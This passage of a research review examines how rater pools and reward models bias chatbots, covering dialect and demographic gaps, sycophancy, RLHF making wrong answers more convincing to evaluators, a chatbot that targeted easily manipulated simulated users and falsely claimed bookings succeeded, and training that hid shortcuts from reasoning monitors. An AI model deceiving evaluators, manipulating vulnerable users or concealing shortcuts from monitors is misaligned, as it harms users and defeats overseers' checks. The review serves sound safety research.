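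The choice of reward model mattered more than the choice of group. In a parallel test with PRISM's international participants, the reward models' match with all participants combined ranged from 0.732 to 0.930. The order of the groups was more stable. In the US data, the group rankings from pairs of reward models had an average correlation of 0.67. The correlation was as high as 0.91 for income groups and 0.83 for political parties, but only 0.05 for citizenship.

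The reward models best matched people from the American South with less formal education. People with more extreme political views and members of some religious groups ranked low. This pattern does not resemble the documented rater pools. For instance, the InstructGPT raters who answered OpenAI's survey were mostly graduates from outside the United States. Those raters did not label the data for Elle's seven models, but it is unlikely that the pools behind all seven leaned toward less educated Southerners.

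The method may explain the result better than recruitment does. If a reward model gives every option nearly the same score, the conversion spreads its imaginary population almost evenly across the options. The model then resembles whichever group is most divided, and groups with strong shared views look badly represented. Elle also tried describing a group in the prompt, for instance by stating that the respondent was a woman, but this did not reliably bring the scores closer to that group's opinions.

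Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, used choices between chatbot replies instead of survey answers. They measured how often nine reward models agreed with PRISM participants about which of two replies was better, then calculated the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest agreement.

| Participants grouped by | Smallest gap among the nine reward models | Largest gap |
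|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.8 points | 5.6 points |
| Age | 1.0 | 5.4 |
| Location | 2.7 | 8.1 |
| Ethnicity | 3.5 | 8.4 |
| English proficiency | 4.2 | 11.1 |
| Religion | 7.8 | 16.1 |

Part of this pattern is a statistical artifact, because the gap between the highest and lowest group tends to grow with the number of groups, and small groups produce extreme values by chance. For one reward model, a gap of 10.1 points between religions was not statistically significant. PRISM participants also rated different conversations, which may explain some of the gaps.

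In a second test, Li and colleagues had language models such as GPT-4o answer controversial questions as a member of each group, and had a reward model score the answers. Answers from a non-religious perspective averaged −6.33, compared with −7.08 for Muslim and −7.23 for Buddhist perspectives. Answers written as a non-binary person averaged −6.02, about half a point below those written as a man or a woman. These scores measure the reward model's response to a chatbot's portrayal of each group, which actual members might not recognize.

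The researchers attribute such gaps to where raters and users live. For example, they suggest that Asian perspectives scored relatively well because many labelers work in Asia. This is a guess, since they had no data on who labeled the comparisons.

### African American Language

*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation. The researchers took 1,843 prompts from a standard reward model test, each with a better and a worse answer, and used a rule-based program to translate the prompts and answers from what they call White Mainstream English into African American Language. The meaning stayed the same, so the models should still have scored the better answer higher.

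Every reward model picked the better answer less often after translation. The average drop was 4 percentage points, the largest was 7, and 12 of the 17 drops were statistically significant. In one case, a user asked for a partner's iPhone PIN. A reward model gave the refusal a higher score for the original prompt, but when the prompt became "What my partner iPhone PIN?", it gave a higher score to an answer that included a PIN.

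Mire and colleagues then compared the scores for the same text in the two varieties. All 17 reward models scored the mainstream version higher, by between 0.44 and 1.03 standard deviations. But with pairs that people had written or translated, six models significantly favored the mainstream version, nine significantly favored the African American version, and two showed no significant difference.

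The rule-based translations may have scored lower partly because they sounded odd. In an earlier evaluation, speakers of the variety rated one set of the program's rules 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness. The human-written pairs are weak evidence for a different reason: most came from Twitter, and the reward models had to score them as replies to an empty prompt, which the models don't normally do. The evidence is therefore stronger for the loss of accuracy than for a general tendency to score the dialect lower.

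Raters could have caused that loss of accuracy, since some raters in the studies by Sap and colleagues were more likely than others to call African American English toxic. But a reward model could also lose accuracy because its training data contained few examples of the dialect, even if every rater judged those examples fairly.

### The same pairs, judged by people and by reward models

Having people judge the controlled pairs too is a more direct test of whether a reward model reflects human preferences. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) did this for five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. GPT-4o rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, for instance turning "exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure" into a sentence about "hemodynamic homeostasis". For each feature, people judged 100 pairs, with three votes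 per pair, and four reward models scored the same pairs.

The models' preference conflicted with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs, most often for jargon and vagueness (over 50%) and least often for list formatting (around 15%). People were slightly less likely to choose an answer with more of features like these (an average correlation of −0.12), while a strong reward model was more likely to score it higher (+0.36).

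All four reward models were trained on Skywork, a public compilation of preference data, so Bharadwaj and colleagues looked there for the origin of these biases. When only one of two answers used a list, the label favored it 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was only 54.4%, a slight lean that had apparently become a strong one in the reward models. An auditor who saw only the reward models would have concluded that the raters strongly preferred jargon.

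For flattery, by contrast, the reward models favored flattering answers about as often as people did, roughly half the time. But they disagreed with the human majority on about 40% of these pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance. A reward model can apparently match how often people prefer flattery without reliably predicting which flattering answers they like.

Some of the disagreement is noise, since a majority of three votes is unreliable when opinions are close. The raters who judged the pairs were also different from those behind the Skywork labels, and in some of the Skywork data, an AI model or the design of the dataset determined which answer was "better". So a conflict between the reward models and the new raters doesn't prove that the models misrepresented the original raters.

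Adding artificial examples that ranked the exaggerated answer lower reduced the conflict between reward models and people by 17.1 percentage points for jargon and 22.8 for vagueness. For flattery, the conflict rose from 40.6% to 44.4%, because the original reward models already favored flattering answers slightly less than people did, and the added examples made the models favor them even less.

### Biases from the prompts and answers

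Raters with no preference for a trait can still produce data that favor it. Suppose that raters don't care whether an answer agrees with the user and choose the more detailed answer 80% of the time. If the agreeing answer is the more detailed one in 70% of comparisons, it wins 62% of them (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2). A reward model trained on these comparisons may learn to reward agreement. The bias arises because the language model that wrote the answers usually gave more detail when it agreed with the user, so different raters with the same preference for detail would produce the same bias.

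A regression that includes both detail and agreement would resolve this example, but only if the researchers had thought to measure detail. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) developed a method that automatically extracts features from the answers without a predefined list. The method separates the preferences a dataset can measure, given the answers it contains, from those raters express.

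Movva and colleagues found that a small number of interpretable features accounted for most of what their method could predict across seven datasets. In votes from LMArena, a public site where users compare chatbots, users tended to vote against refusals, often in favor of toxic content. Movva and colleagues also improved predictions on the five-country dataset of Zhang and colleagues by giving individual raters their own weights for subjective features. This is some evidence that part of the signal in that dataset reflects differences between individual raters.

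### Biases from the language model

Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, which has learned associations from its training text. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, examined ten leading reward models, some built from Meta's Llama and others from Google's Gemma. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every word or word fragment in each model's vocabulary as a possible answer. One developer had trained a Llama and a Gemma reward model on the same preference data, but the Llama version gave its highest scores to variants of "Freedom" and the Gemma version to variants of "Love".

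To check whether this was a general pattern, the researchers used a list of words that psychologists associate with individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", or with relationships, such as "friends" and "family". Half of their 54 versions of the question asked for something good, and half asked for something bad, such as "the worst thing ever". When the question asked for something good, Llama reward models ranked achievement words higher than Gemma reward models did, and relationship words lower. The pattern reversed when the question asked for something bad. The differences were about 0.4 standard deviations. The same contrast appeared in the word probabilities of the Llama and Gemma models before any preference training.

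Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma, using the same comparisons and settings for both. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed open. Removing most of it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. Reward models built from Alibaba's Qwen still differed from the other two after 100,000. A gap also remained in another team's Llama and Gemma reward models after more than 630,000 comparisons. However, that team's training method deliberately preserved the original language model's abilities and may have preserved its leanings too.

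These experiments hold the raters constant, so the remaining difference can't come from them. The experiments used one-word answers about values, such as love and freedom, but the same thing could plausibly happen with errors that raters miss. If raters' choices contain no information about an error, the reward model may still penalize or reward it, depending on what the language model had already learned.

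The preference data matter as well. Two of the reward models that Li and colleagues audited share a base model, Mistral 7B, but were trained on different data. The gap in agreement between religious groups was 14.9 points for one and 9.9 for the other. The two datasets differ in their prompts and answers as well as their labels, so this comparison still doesn't isolate the raters' effect.

### Sycophancy before preference training

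The finished chatbot may owe its faults to earlier stages of training. Sharma and colleagues noticed that Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, followed this up with three open models whose developers had released a copy after each stage. One of their tests uses requests for personal advice and measures how often the model validates the user, avoids giving direct guidance or accepts a questionable premise:

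| Model | After pretraining | After imitating example answers | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% |

Nearly all of the increase in sycophancy came from training models to imitate example answers. Across three tests and three models, preference training raised sycophancy in four of nine cases, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choices of training data may be more to blame than human preferences.

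The results are good evidence that preference training needn't be the main source of sycophancy, but weaker evidence about human raters, because GPT-4o, not people, judged the comparisons in Tülu 3's preference data. Example answers may also come from older chatbots trained on human ratings, so raters' preferences could enter a model through a training stage that doesn't appear to involve them.

The type of sycophancy matters too. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) studied 13 copies of open models from five families and found that abandoning a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent after pretraining but present in every model with further training. Yang and colleagues had found similar behavior most common right after pretraining, when models gave up correct answers in 59–78% of cases. The studies may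 disagree because a model at that stage hasn't been trained for conversation, so its behavior depends heavily on how researchers present the exchange. Yao and colleagues' group of models with further training includes some trained only to imitate example answers, so their result doesn't isolate the effect of preference training either.

To attribute a bias to the raters, researchers would have to give two pools the same prompts and answers, then train a separate reward model on each pool's labels, starting both from the same language model. MultiPref has suitable labels because crowd and expert raters judged the same comparisons. But it contains only about 10,000 comparisons, a tenth of the number Christian and colleagues needed to overcome a difference between language models. With so little data, the shared starting model could make the two pools look more alike than they are.

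## Training experiments: what models learn from raters who miss things

Rating experiments measure what people overlook, and audits measure what reward models score highly. A chatbot trained on flawed feedback could still turn out fine, because training is only approximate and the starting model may rarely make the relevant error. To find out, researchers have to train a policy on feedback with a known weakness and measure how its behavior changes. They need correct answers from a source other than those raters, or they will not count the errors the raters missed. A second run with accurate feedback also helps, because if the same change appears there, the flawed feedback did not cause it.

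### People judge a policy before and after RLHF

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) started this line of work with the experiment in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained two language models with 7 billion parameters each. One answered questions about long passages by choosing between a correct answer and a tempting wrong one, then arguing for its choice. The other wrote short programs for a benchmark with an average of 34 tests per problem, and a program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem.

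For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models. The task-specific model was trained on people's judgments of answers and arguments, made with no time limit. The general model was trained on 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, since renamed LMArena.

For programming, the researchers had too few human evaluations to train a reward model, so they imitated a human rater with a simple rule. People in a pilot study had mostly checked programs by writing a few easy tests, 2.4 per program on average. The researchers therefore rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark. This rule correlated with people's verdicts at 0.59, nearly as high as the correlation between one person's verdicts and another's (0.63). Actual correctness correlated with people's verdicts at only 0.49.

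Separate groups of people then judged outputs from the policies before and after RLHF, without knowing which was which. For the reading task, 35 native English speakers hired through Upwork had the passage and three minutes to judge each answer. For the programming task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. The researchers had hired 45 people for reading and 20 for programming, then dropped those who did badly, carelessly or dishonestly in a trial round. Raters earned more for correct verdicts. Raters on public sites often work under worse conditions. Wen and colleagues mention untrained, anonymous users who spend about a minute on each judgment.

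RLHF barely changed how often the policies were right, but people approved of their answers more often:

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Wrong verdicts, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
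| Evaluators who made more mistakes after RLHF | 71% | 76% | 90% |

The false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that people accept as correct, rose by up to 24.1 percentage points for reading and by 18.3 for programming.

Nearly all of the extra approval went to wrong answers. Accepting a wrong answer raises both approval and the number of wrong verdicts, while accepting a correct one raises approval but reduces wrong verdicts. If correctness stayed constant, accepted wrong answers therefore grew by half the sum of the increases in approval and wrong verdicts. That is about 14.3 points for programming, the entire rise in approval, and 8.4 of the 9.4 points for reading with the general reward. For reading with the task-specific reward, it is 10.8 points, more than the total rise of 6.0, so people must also have accepted fewer correct answers than before.

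The table also gives an upper limit on the detection share, because someone who notices that an answer is wrong won't call it correct. For reading, this limit fell from 59% to 35% with one reward and from 53% to 30% with the other. The break-even point of one third in the medical example was calculated with a fixed detection share, but in this experiment the share probably fell during training.

The evaluators put in at least as much effort after the model's RLHF training as before. On the reading task, they used their full three minutes both times. On the programs, they spent slightly longer after RLHF (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. On the reading task, they accepted more wrong answers with complete confidence after RLHF.

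### What had changed in the wrong answers

Before RLHF, the reading policy often contradicted itself when defending a wrong answer and sometimes invented irrelevant evidence. After RLHF, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more believable. The programming policy's wrong programs also became harder to read and more likely to pass the evaluators' own tests. One of them passed all of an evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's. The policy's program for the same problem before RLHF passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, but its mistake was easy to find.

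Training that selects for errors raters miss would produce this pattern without any intent to deceive. Wen and colleagues call the effect "unintended sophistry" because the developers did not aim for it.

The researchers also tested a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. An earlier team had used such a probe to detect flawed code from a model deliberately trained to sabotage programs on cue. On that model, the probe scored 99.3% on a measure where chance is 50%, but on the RLHF policy it did little better than chance. The policy's errors may be nothing like the other model's sabotage, or the probe may just not work on a different model. Either way, developers can't assume that a detector built for deliberate deception will find errors that training has made convincing.

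### The control run

To check that flawed feedback was responsible, Wen and colleagues repeated the training with a perfect reward, which the policy earned only by choosing the correct answer or passing every test. People judged the results on 160 of the original 250 questions.

Correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell. The false positive rate increased much less than it had with the flawed rewards. On the reading task, the policy had no incentive to improve its arguments, and people often found them unconvincing and marked themselves unsure. On the programs, people became more confident, and their confidence matched the facts better.

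The control rules out the idea that any reinforcement learning would have made wrong answers this much more convincing. It doesn't show why the original rewards were flawed. They might have reflected human weaknesses, as Wen and colleagues believe, or a mistake in the code might have made them worse than the human judgments behind them. The perfect reward would remove either problem because it replaces the reward model altogether.

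### A failed replication

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that mistakes in the code explain much of the result. They reviewed the code and reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and especially easy to exploit. They discuss problems in all three settings but tried to replicate only one, where they found no evidence for the original claims after correcting the problems.

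One possible cause of the problem is that the task-specific reward model was not given the passage. The original paper's appendix lists the model's inputs as the question, the answer options, the chosen answer and the argument. If that list is complete, the reward model could not have checked a quotation against the text, however careful its raters were. A reader of the critique's forum version, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, asked the AI model Fable 5 to look for bugs in the original code. Fable 5 reported truncated inputs and possible errors in the training algorithm, but the reader had not checked these findings.

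The dispute is about the training, and the evaluators' verdicts still show that people accepted more wrong answers after it. A reward computed without the evidence resembles feedback from raters who never check it, so the experiment still helps show what happens when feedback mostly ignores the evidence. It offers much weaker support for the claim that ordinary human feedback is that flawed, or that standard RLHF would raise false positives by 18 to 24 points. Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. They consider this clear in theory and say it has already happened in practice.

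No one appears to have published a successful replication of the full design, in which people judge the policy before and after RLHF. In November 2026, *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, a preregistered study of open models with 8 to 72 billion parameters, still described Wen and colleagues' experiment as the closest prior result.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) offers some related support. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the evaluators' top rating, an increase of 48%, but misleading language also became more common. On a test of political neutrality, vague qualifiers rose by about 9.8%, empty rhetoric by 6.1%, and unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with selected truths) by about 4% each. These figures count misleading wording but don't measure whether anyone believed it, so they can't substitute for Wen and colleagues' false positive rates.

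### Simulated users, some of them easy to manipulate

Carroll, who co-wrote the critique, had earlier helped lead a training experiment with a different design. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by a language model. They simulated the users because experiments with real people would have been expensive and, in some of the situations, possibly unethical. The chatbot was Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, which had already gone through safety training.

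In the first set of runs, harmful behavior could earn good ratings from every simulated user. Some users asked for support in doing something dangerous and rewarded the chatbot for agreeing. Others wanted a ticket, but the booking tool failed and they couldn't see the error. They tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had gone through. This shows in practice the hidden-log problem that Lang and colleagues described in theory. Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds of training. It also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

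Williams and colleagues then simulated a more realistic population of users in therapy-like conversations. Most users rated only sound advice highly, but a minority still rewarded harmful encouragement. Each user's background text contained clues to which kind they were. Even when only 2% of users were easily manipulated, the chatbot learned to recognize them and gave harmful encouragement almost exclusively to them, while treating the others appropriately. The effect showed little sign of fading as the share of vulnerable users shrank, and it persisted when the background text no longer described them as gullible.

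The experiment shows that a model can learn in training to find and exploit such a difference when the text reveals it. It can't show how many real people would reward harmful advice, because the researchers wrote that tendency into the simulation. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, also did most of the scoring. Williams and colleagues respond that their conclusion requires only a small minority of real users to reward harmful advice.

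When the researchers let a trained chatbot write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. Some of the reasoning described manipulating the user for the user's own benefit. They don't treat this as proof of intent, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it arrives at a reply.

### Small groups inside a rater pool

A pool's average detection share can hide this problem. Suppose that 98% of the raters in the medical example always notice the error and 2% never do. If the policy's input doesn't indicate who will rate the reply, the flawed reply wins only 11% of comparisons, and training almost eliminates it for everyone, including the raters who would miss the error.

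Now suppose the prompts reveal which group a rater belongs to. The flawed reply still loses on most prompts, but it wins 70% of comparisons on prompts from the other 2%. At an optimization strength of 5, its frequency on those prompts rises from 10% to 88%, and it nearly disappears elsewhere. Across all prompts, the error falls from 10% of answers to 1.8%, so training appears to have worked. An auditor who read 100 random conversations would have about a one-in-six chance of seeing no flawed replies.

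Williams and colleagues point out that paid raters are usually less exposed to such targeting than users, because the policy normally has no information about the person who will judge its answer. It can exploit only weaknesses common enough to raise its reward across the whole pool. They name an exception in Bai and colleagues' project at Anthropic, where raters held the conversations themselves and could reveal personal information.

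Similar conditions could arise without any conversation if a company assigns work by language or subject. If only three people in a pool read Bengali, they supply all the ratings for Bengali prompts, and any policy can recognize Bengali. The blind spots of those three raters determine what the policy learns to do in that language, however vigilant the other raters are. No one seems to have tested this with human raters, but it follows from how the reward depends on the prompt. A developer would need a separate detection share for each language and subject, because the overall figure could look excellent even if the share for one of them were poor.

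Standard tests may not detect the problem either. Williams and colleagues tested their chatbots on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, and the version trained with 2% vulnerable users scored no worse than the original model.

### Penalties that reach only visible faults

Adding ordinary safety data to the training did not help much in Williams and colleagues' experiments, even when it made up 75% of the total. It did improve the chatbot's benchmark scores, which made the harmful behavior harder to detect.

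They also had a second language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often reduced the harm. In the booking task, however, the chatbot went from lying about successful bookings to discouraging users from booking at all, which the filter was less likely to recognize as harmful. A second judge helps with faults it can detect, but training can shift the model toward harmful behavior that the judge misses.

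Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), estimates what happens when training acts on a model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but signs of them in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the training process could no longer see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This was a small run that did not contribute to any released model, and it did not study rater pools. It is relevant here only because training suppressed the visible sign of a fault and left the fault in place.

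### Whether raters' traits pass through neutral conversations

The experiments so far concern faults that raters reward directly. A pool might also influence a model in ways unrelated to what its raters judge. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model could pick up another model's fondness for owls by training on number sequences that model wrote. If human preferences carried similar traces, ratings of small talk could affect a chatbot's political opinions.

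Researchers at Stanford looked for this "subliminal preference transfer" using data from PRISM. They used only conversations with no assigned value-laden or controversial subject, taking about 600 comparisons each from the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile and Mexico. They then trained a separate copy of a small Qwen model on each country's choices and asked all four copies questions from international opinion surveys.

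The copies did not reliably match the opinions of the countries whose raters had trained them any better than those of other countries. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the US and UK copies matched their own country about 0.02 better than they matched the other countries on average. The Mexican and Chilean copies matched theirs 0.02 and 0.03 worse. All four differences were small enough to be due to chance.

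The US and UK copies differed slightly in style. The US copy used more colons and a little more varied vocabulary, and the UK copy used more question marks. The researchers found no reliable difference in the other 19 features they measured. A classifier that used these features to tell US from UK text was right 53% of the time, barely better than guessing.

This is only weak evidence that raters' traits don't transfer. The model had only half a billion parameters, and 600 comparisons is far fewer than Christian and colleagues needed to overcome a difference between language models. Even the stylistic differences may not come from the raters, because each copy trained on different conversations as well as different preferences.

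### What has not been tried with human pools

No published experiment appears to have varied the human rater pool, held everything else fixed, and measured the resulting policies' errors. To run one, developers would need to train a separate policy on each pool's labels for the same answers, then have independent experts count each policy's errors.

Wen and colleagues came closer to this than they seem to have intended. One of their two reward models for the reading task used judgments from evaluators with no time limit, and the other used judgments from visitors to a public website. The false positive rate rose by nearly the same amount with each, 24.1 and 23.5 points. Taken at face value, this would suggest that unlimited time offered no protection. But the two groups judged different material in different formats, and the alleged bugs may have affected both runs. Wen and colleagues list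 the lack of evaluators with varying ability among their study's limitations.

Removing unreliable raters is a simpler way to vary a pool, but no one knows how much it would help. Ghafouri and colleagues showed that filtering out inconsistent raters changes verdicts about harm, but did not establish whether this would improve a reward model.

*REALM* (2026) introduces a training method that accounts for each annotator's reliability and tests it on different simulated pools. In one test, the annotators' expertise ranged evenly from 0.9 down to 0.1. The method beat ordinary training on the same labels by 5.9 percentage points with three annotators and 5.0 with ten. In another test, one reliable annotator worked alongside others who answered almost at random. With ten annotators, ordinary training fell toward chance on one set of questions, while the new method did 32.3 points better because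 it could identify the reliable annotator.

These simulated annotators made random mistakes, which made it possible to identify the reliable one. But when human raters share a blind spot, an expert who catches an error the others miss may look unreliable.

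## Reports and documents on paid raters at work

Human raters work for companies that time them, check their answers and decide whether to give them more work. They may also worry about paying rent or losing their accounts. These pressures, which simulated annotators don't face, could affect which faults raters report. Most public information about raters' working conditions comes from journalists, unions and leaked documents.

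### Who the raters are and who hires them

AI developers usually hire raters through other companies. Silva mapped these suppliers for SOMO, a Dutch research organization, in *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, and found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together used at least 30 of them. Twenty of the 30 had their headquarters in the United States, but many such companies recruit worldwide, and Silva cites complaints or strikes by data workers in Kenya, the Philippines and Ireland. Where a supplier is based is therefore weak evidence of who its raters are.

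Outsourcing firms such as Appen and TELUS Digital typically hire people as employees or contractors to serve a client. Crowd platforms such as Clickworker and Scale AI offer tasks to a large online workforce of independent contractors, who generally earn money per task and only if the client accepts the result. Mercor, founded in 2023, also uses independent contractors, but it advertises their professional credentials. For *You Could Be Next*, a report for The Verge and New York Magazine, Dzieza (2026) interviewed more than 30 people who do this kind of work. Job listings were for lawyers and bankers, but also for chefs, police sergeants and experts in early-teen humor.

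No one has a reliable count of the workforce. Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. Scale AI claims to have more than 700,000 graduates, though many of them may rarely work.

The best source on ordinary raters in the United States is *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by AWU-CWA, a union of Google workers, and TechEquity, an advocacy group. They surveyed 160 data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. Respondents worked for 28 vendors and had typically been with their current one for a year. Of those who gave their race or gender, 80% were white and 52% were women. The two groups recruited through social media and worker networks, so people with complaints may have been more likely to take part. Some respondents rated search results or moderated content instead of judging chatbot answers.

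Pay varies widely. According to AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, in early December 2026 the best-paying platform typically advertised a median rate more than four times that of the worst-paying platform for the same kind of work. The highest rate in the table below comes from PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). The figures for Google's "super raters", many of whom have advanced degrees, come from Allwork.Space's summary of a WIRED investigation.

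| Work | Hourly pay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| US data workers in the 2025 survey | $15 (median) | AWU-CWA and TechEquity |
| Google super raters employed by the vendor GlobalLogic | $28–32 | Allwork.Space |
| The same work through a third party | $18–22 | Allwork.Space |
| Tagging Instagram videos for Meta through Mercor | $21, later $16 | Dzieza |
| Law, medicine and finance, by platform | $24–300 (advertised) | AITraining.jobs |
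| Attorneys | Up to $400 (advertised) | PYMNTS |

Advertised rates can be much higher than what people earn over a week. In the survey, 66% of respondents spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and only 30% received any pay for waiting. None of these figures measures whether better-paid raters catch more errors.

Jobs can also end abruptly. According to Silva, Google ended its contract with Appen in 2024, a year after US workers on the project won a raise from $10 to $14.50 an hour. Google said it wanted to improve efficiency and would move the work to new suppliers. When a developer changes vendors, it gets a different rater pool, and what it learned about the old pool's blind spots may no longer apply.

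### From choosing answers to writing criteria

Many experts now write rubrics, which are checklists of what a good answer must contain. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) compares writing rubrics to designing the bar exam. Dzieza reports that AI companies turned to rubrics after training on human grades had produced chatbots that sounded intelligent but made too many mistakes for practical use. Models had improved faster at programming, where a computer can check whether code works. Rubrics were meant to bring similar checks to fields such as finance and advertising.

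For the question about introducing a dog to a cat, an expert's rubric might award points for a slow introduction and separate safe spaces, and deduct points for an unsupported statistic. A grader who knows nothing about pets could then apply it, so one expert's knowledge can improve many other people's judgments.

But a fault that the rubric doesn't cover may not lower an answer's score. Suppose that one expert in ten would think to require a warning about a dangerous drug interaction. If a single expert writes each rubric, 90% of the rubrics will lack this requirement, however many people grade the answers. If ten experts contributed independently to each rubric, 65% of the rubrics would include it. A developer who uses rubrics therefore has to worry about the blind spots of the people who write them as well as those of the graders.

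Rubric writing is one stage of a longer process. Dzieza describes some workers who grade other people's rubrics and others who write ideal answers or explain the reasoning behind them. Labs sometimes want rubrics only for "stumpers", prompts that their model can't yet handle. To submit a stumper, a worker has to recognize that the model has failed, so if the worker mistakes a wrong answer for a correct one, that prompt probably won't enter the dataset.

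One linguist told Dzieza that he used to submit three or four rubrics a week, but by late 2025 he was lucky to manage one, because the model kept finding the right papers on even obscure theories and languages. The models had evidently improved, but his output would also have fallen if some of their remaining errors had become too subtle for him to spot.

Less specialized grading continues too. In November 2026, the science writer Horgan (2026) published a recruiting email in *Should an AI Hater Take Cash from an AI Firm?* The email is about Mercor's network of "generalists", who write prompts and reference answers and grade models on general reasoning.

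### Project Lily

The most detailed recent account of raters judging chatbot replies is *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), an article on the technology news site 404 Media based on leaked OpenAI documents. Cox examined instruction guides, internal chat channels and the rating system. Hundreds of contractors work on the project. Each reads a real ChatGPT user's prompt, which can include a whole conversation, writes a summary of what the user wants, and then rates and critiques several replies.

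Under one guide, an excellent reply understands the user's intent, gives helpful and accurate assistance, and has a "clear, natural and appropriately warm" style. The documents also show contractors training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic and to avoid presenting itself as human. The raters don't see usernames, but they sometimes see a summary of the user's past requests and possible location.

This procedure collects information that a preference comparison leaves out. If a rater gives a high score to a reply containing an error, the critique may show whether they missed the error or noticed it and considered it minor. The summary could show that a rater misunderstood the request, which a reviewer might otherwise mistake for a difference in taste.

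Anthropic's 2022 raters judged replies to their own messages. Project Lily's raters judge replies to strangers, which may also make them less inclined to reward flattery, but they could still reward sycophancy by accident if they share a user's misconception.

The leaked documents show that OpenAI considers sycophancy a fault that raters should look for. They don't establish how often raters find it.

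### Time limits

Interviews and leaks can show that a practice exists, but not how common it is or how it affects a model. To measure the effect on a model, researchers would have to match raters' working conditions to their labels, and those labels to the models trained on them.

Many workers have reported time pressure, and their accounts are consistent. In the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey, 69% of respondents had to meet an "average estimated time" for their tasks. More than half of these said the time allowed was often too short to do the task accurately. One worker on Google projects described checking facts all day with five minutes per task. Another recalled the head of the rating projects telling workers, "You better get your times down or you won't have a job".

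Some of this pressure comes from how labs buy data. Dzieza explains that a lab tries out one batch and then asks for something slightly different. If the new instructions make each task take longer than the vendor estimated, the vendor cuts pay or tries to get people to work faster.

Slow work can reduce a rater's income. A rater at Telus told the survey's organizers that the company pays only for the estimated time, so ten minutes on a five-minute task earns five minutes' pay. At $14 an hour, a rate other Telus workers reported, this works out to $7 for each hour worked. Such a rater loses money by taking extra time to check a suspicious claim, but not by missing an error unless a reviewer finds it. On some projects at the platform Outlier, workers received nothing for tasks that expired at a fixed time limit. One such task gave workers two hours to provoke a model into misbehaving, with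 no pay if they failed.

Time limits can also affect who rates which answers. More than 60% said they at least occasionally skipped tasks or passed them on because the estimated time was too short. Passing a task on protects the data if the next person has more time or knowledge, but if everyone faces the same limit, the longest and hardest answers probably end up with the people most willing to rush.

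Some workers respond to pressure by working unrecorded time rather than taking less care. A television writer told Dzieza that he turned off Mercor's monitoring software while reading instructions, and kept working unpaid when he went over the target time. He had seen colleagues mention in the group chat that they had exceeded the target, and the next day they were gone. In cases like his, the recorded time is shorter than the time actually worked, so a developer can't rely on these records to identify careless ratings.

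Tight time limits probably lower the share of errors raters catch, but these accounts don't show by how much. In Wu and Aji's experiment, the people who caught more errors spent longer on each comparison, but they were also better educated, so the extra time may not explain the difference.

### Unclear standards and unfamiliar subjects

Only 14% of the survey's respondents said their employer had made it completely clear how to remain in good standing. A GlobalLogic worker said she received almost no training and had to meet a 97% accuracy rate, based on guidelines that didn't cover the range of AI responses she had to rate. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's headline finding is that 87% regularly received tasks they weren't adequately trained for. Their detailed results are less dramatic, though still substantial, with 20% saying this happened several times a day, 26% several times a week, and 37%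 at least once a month.

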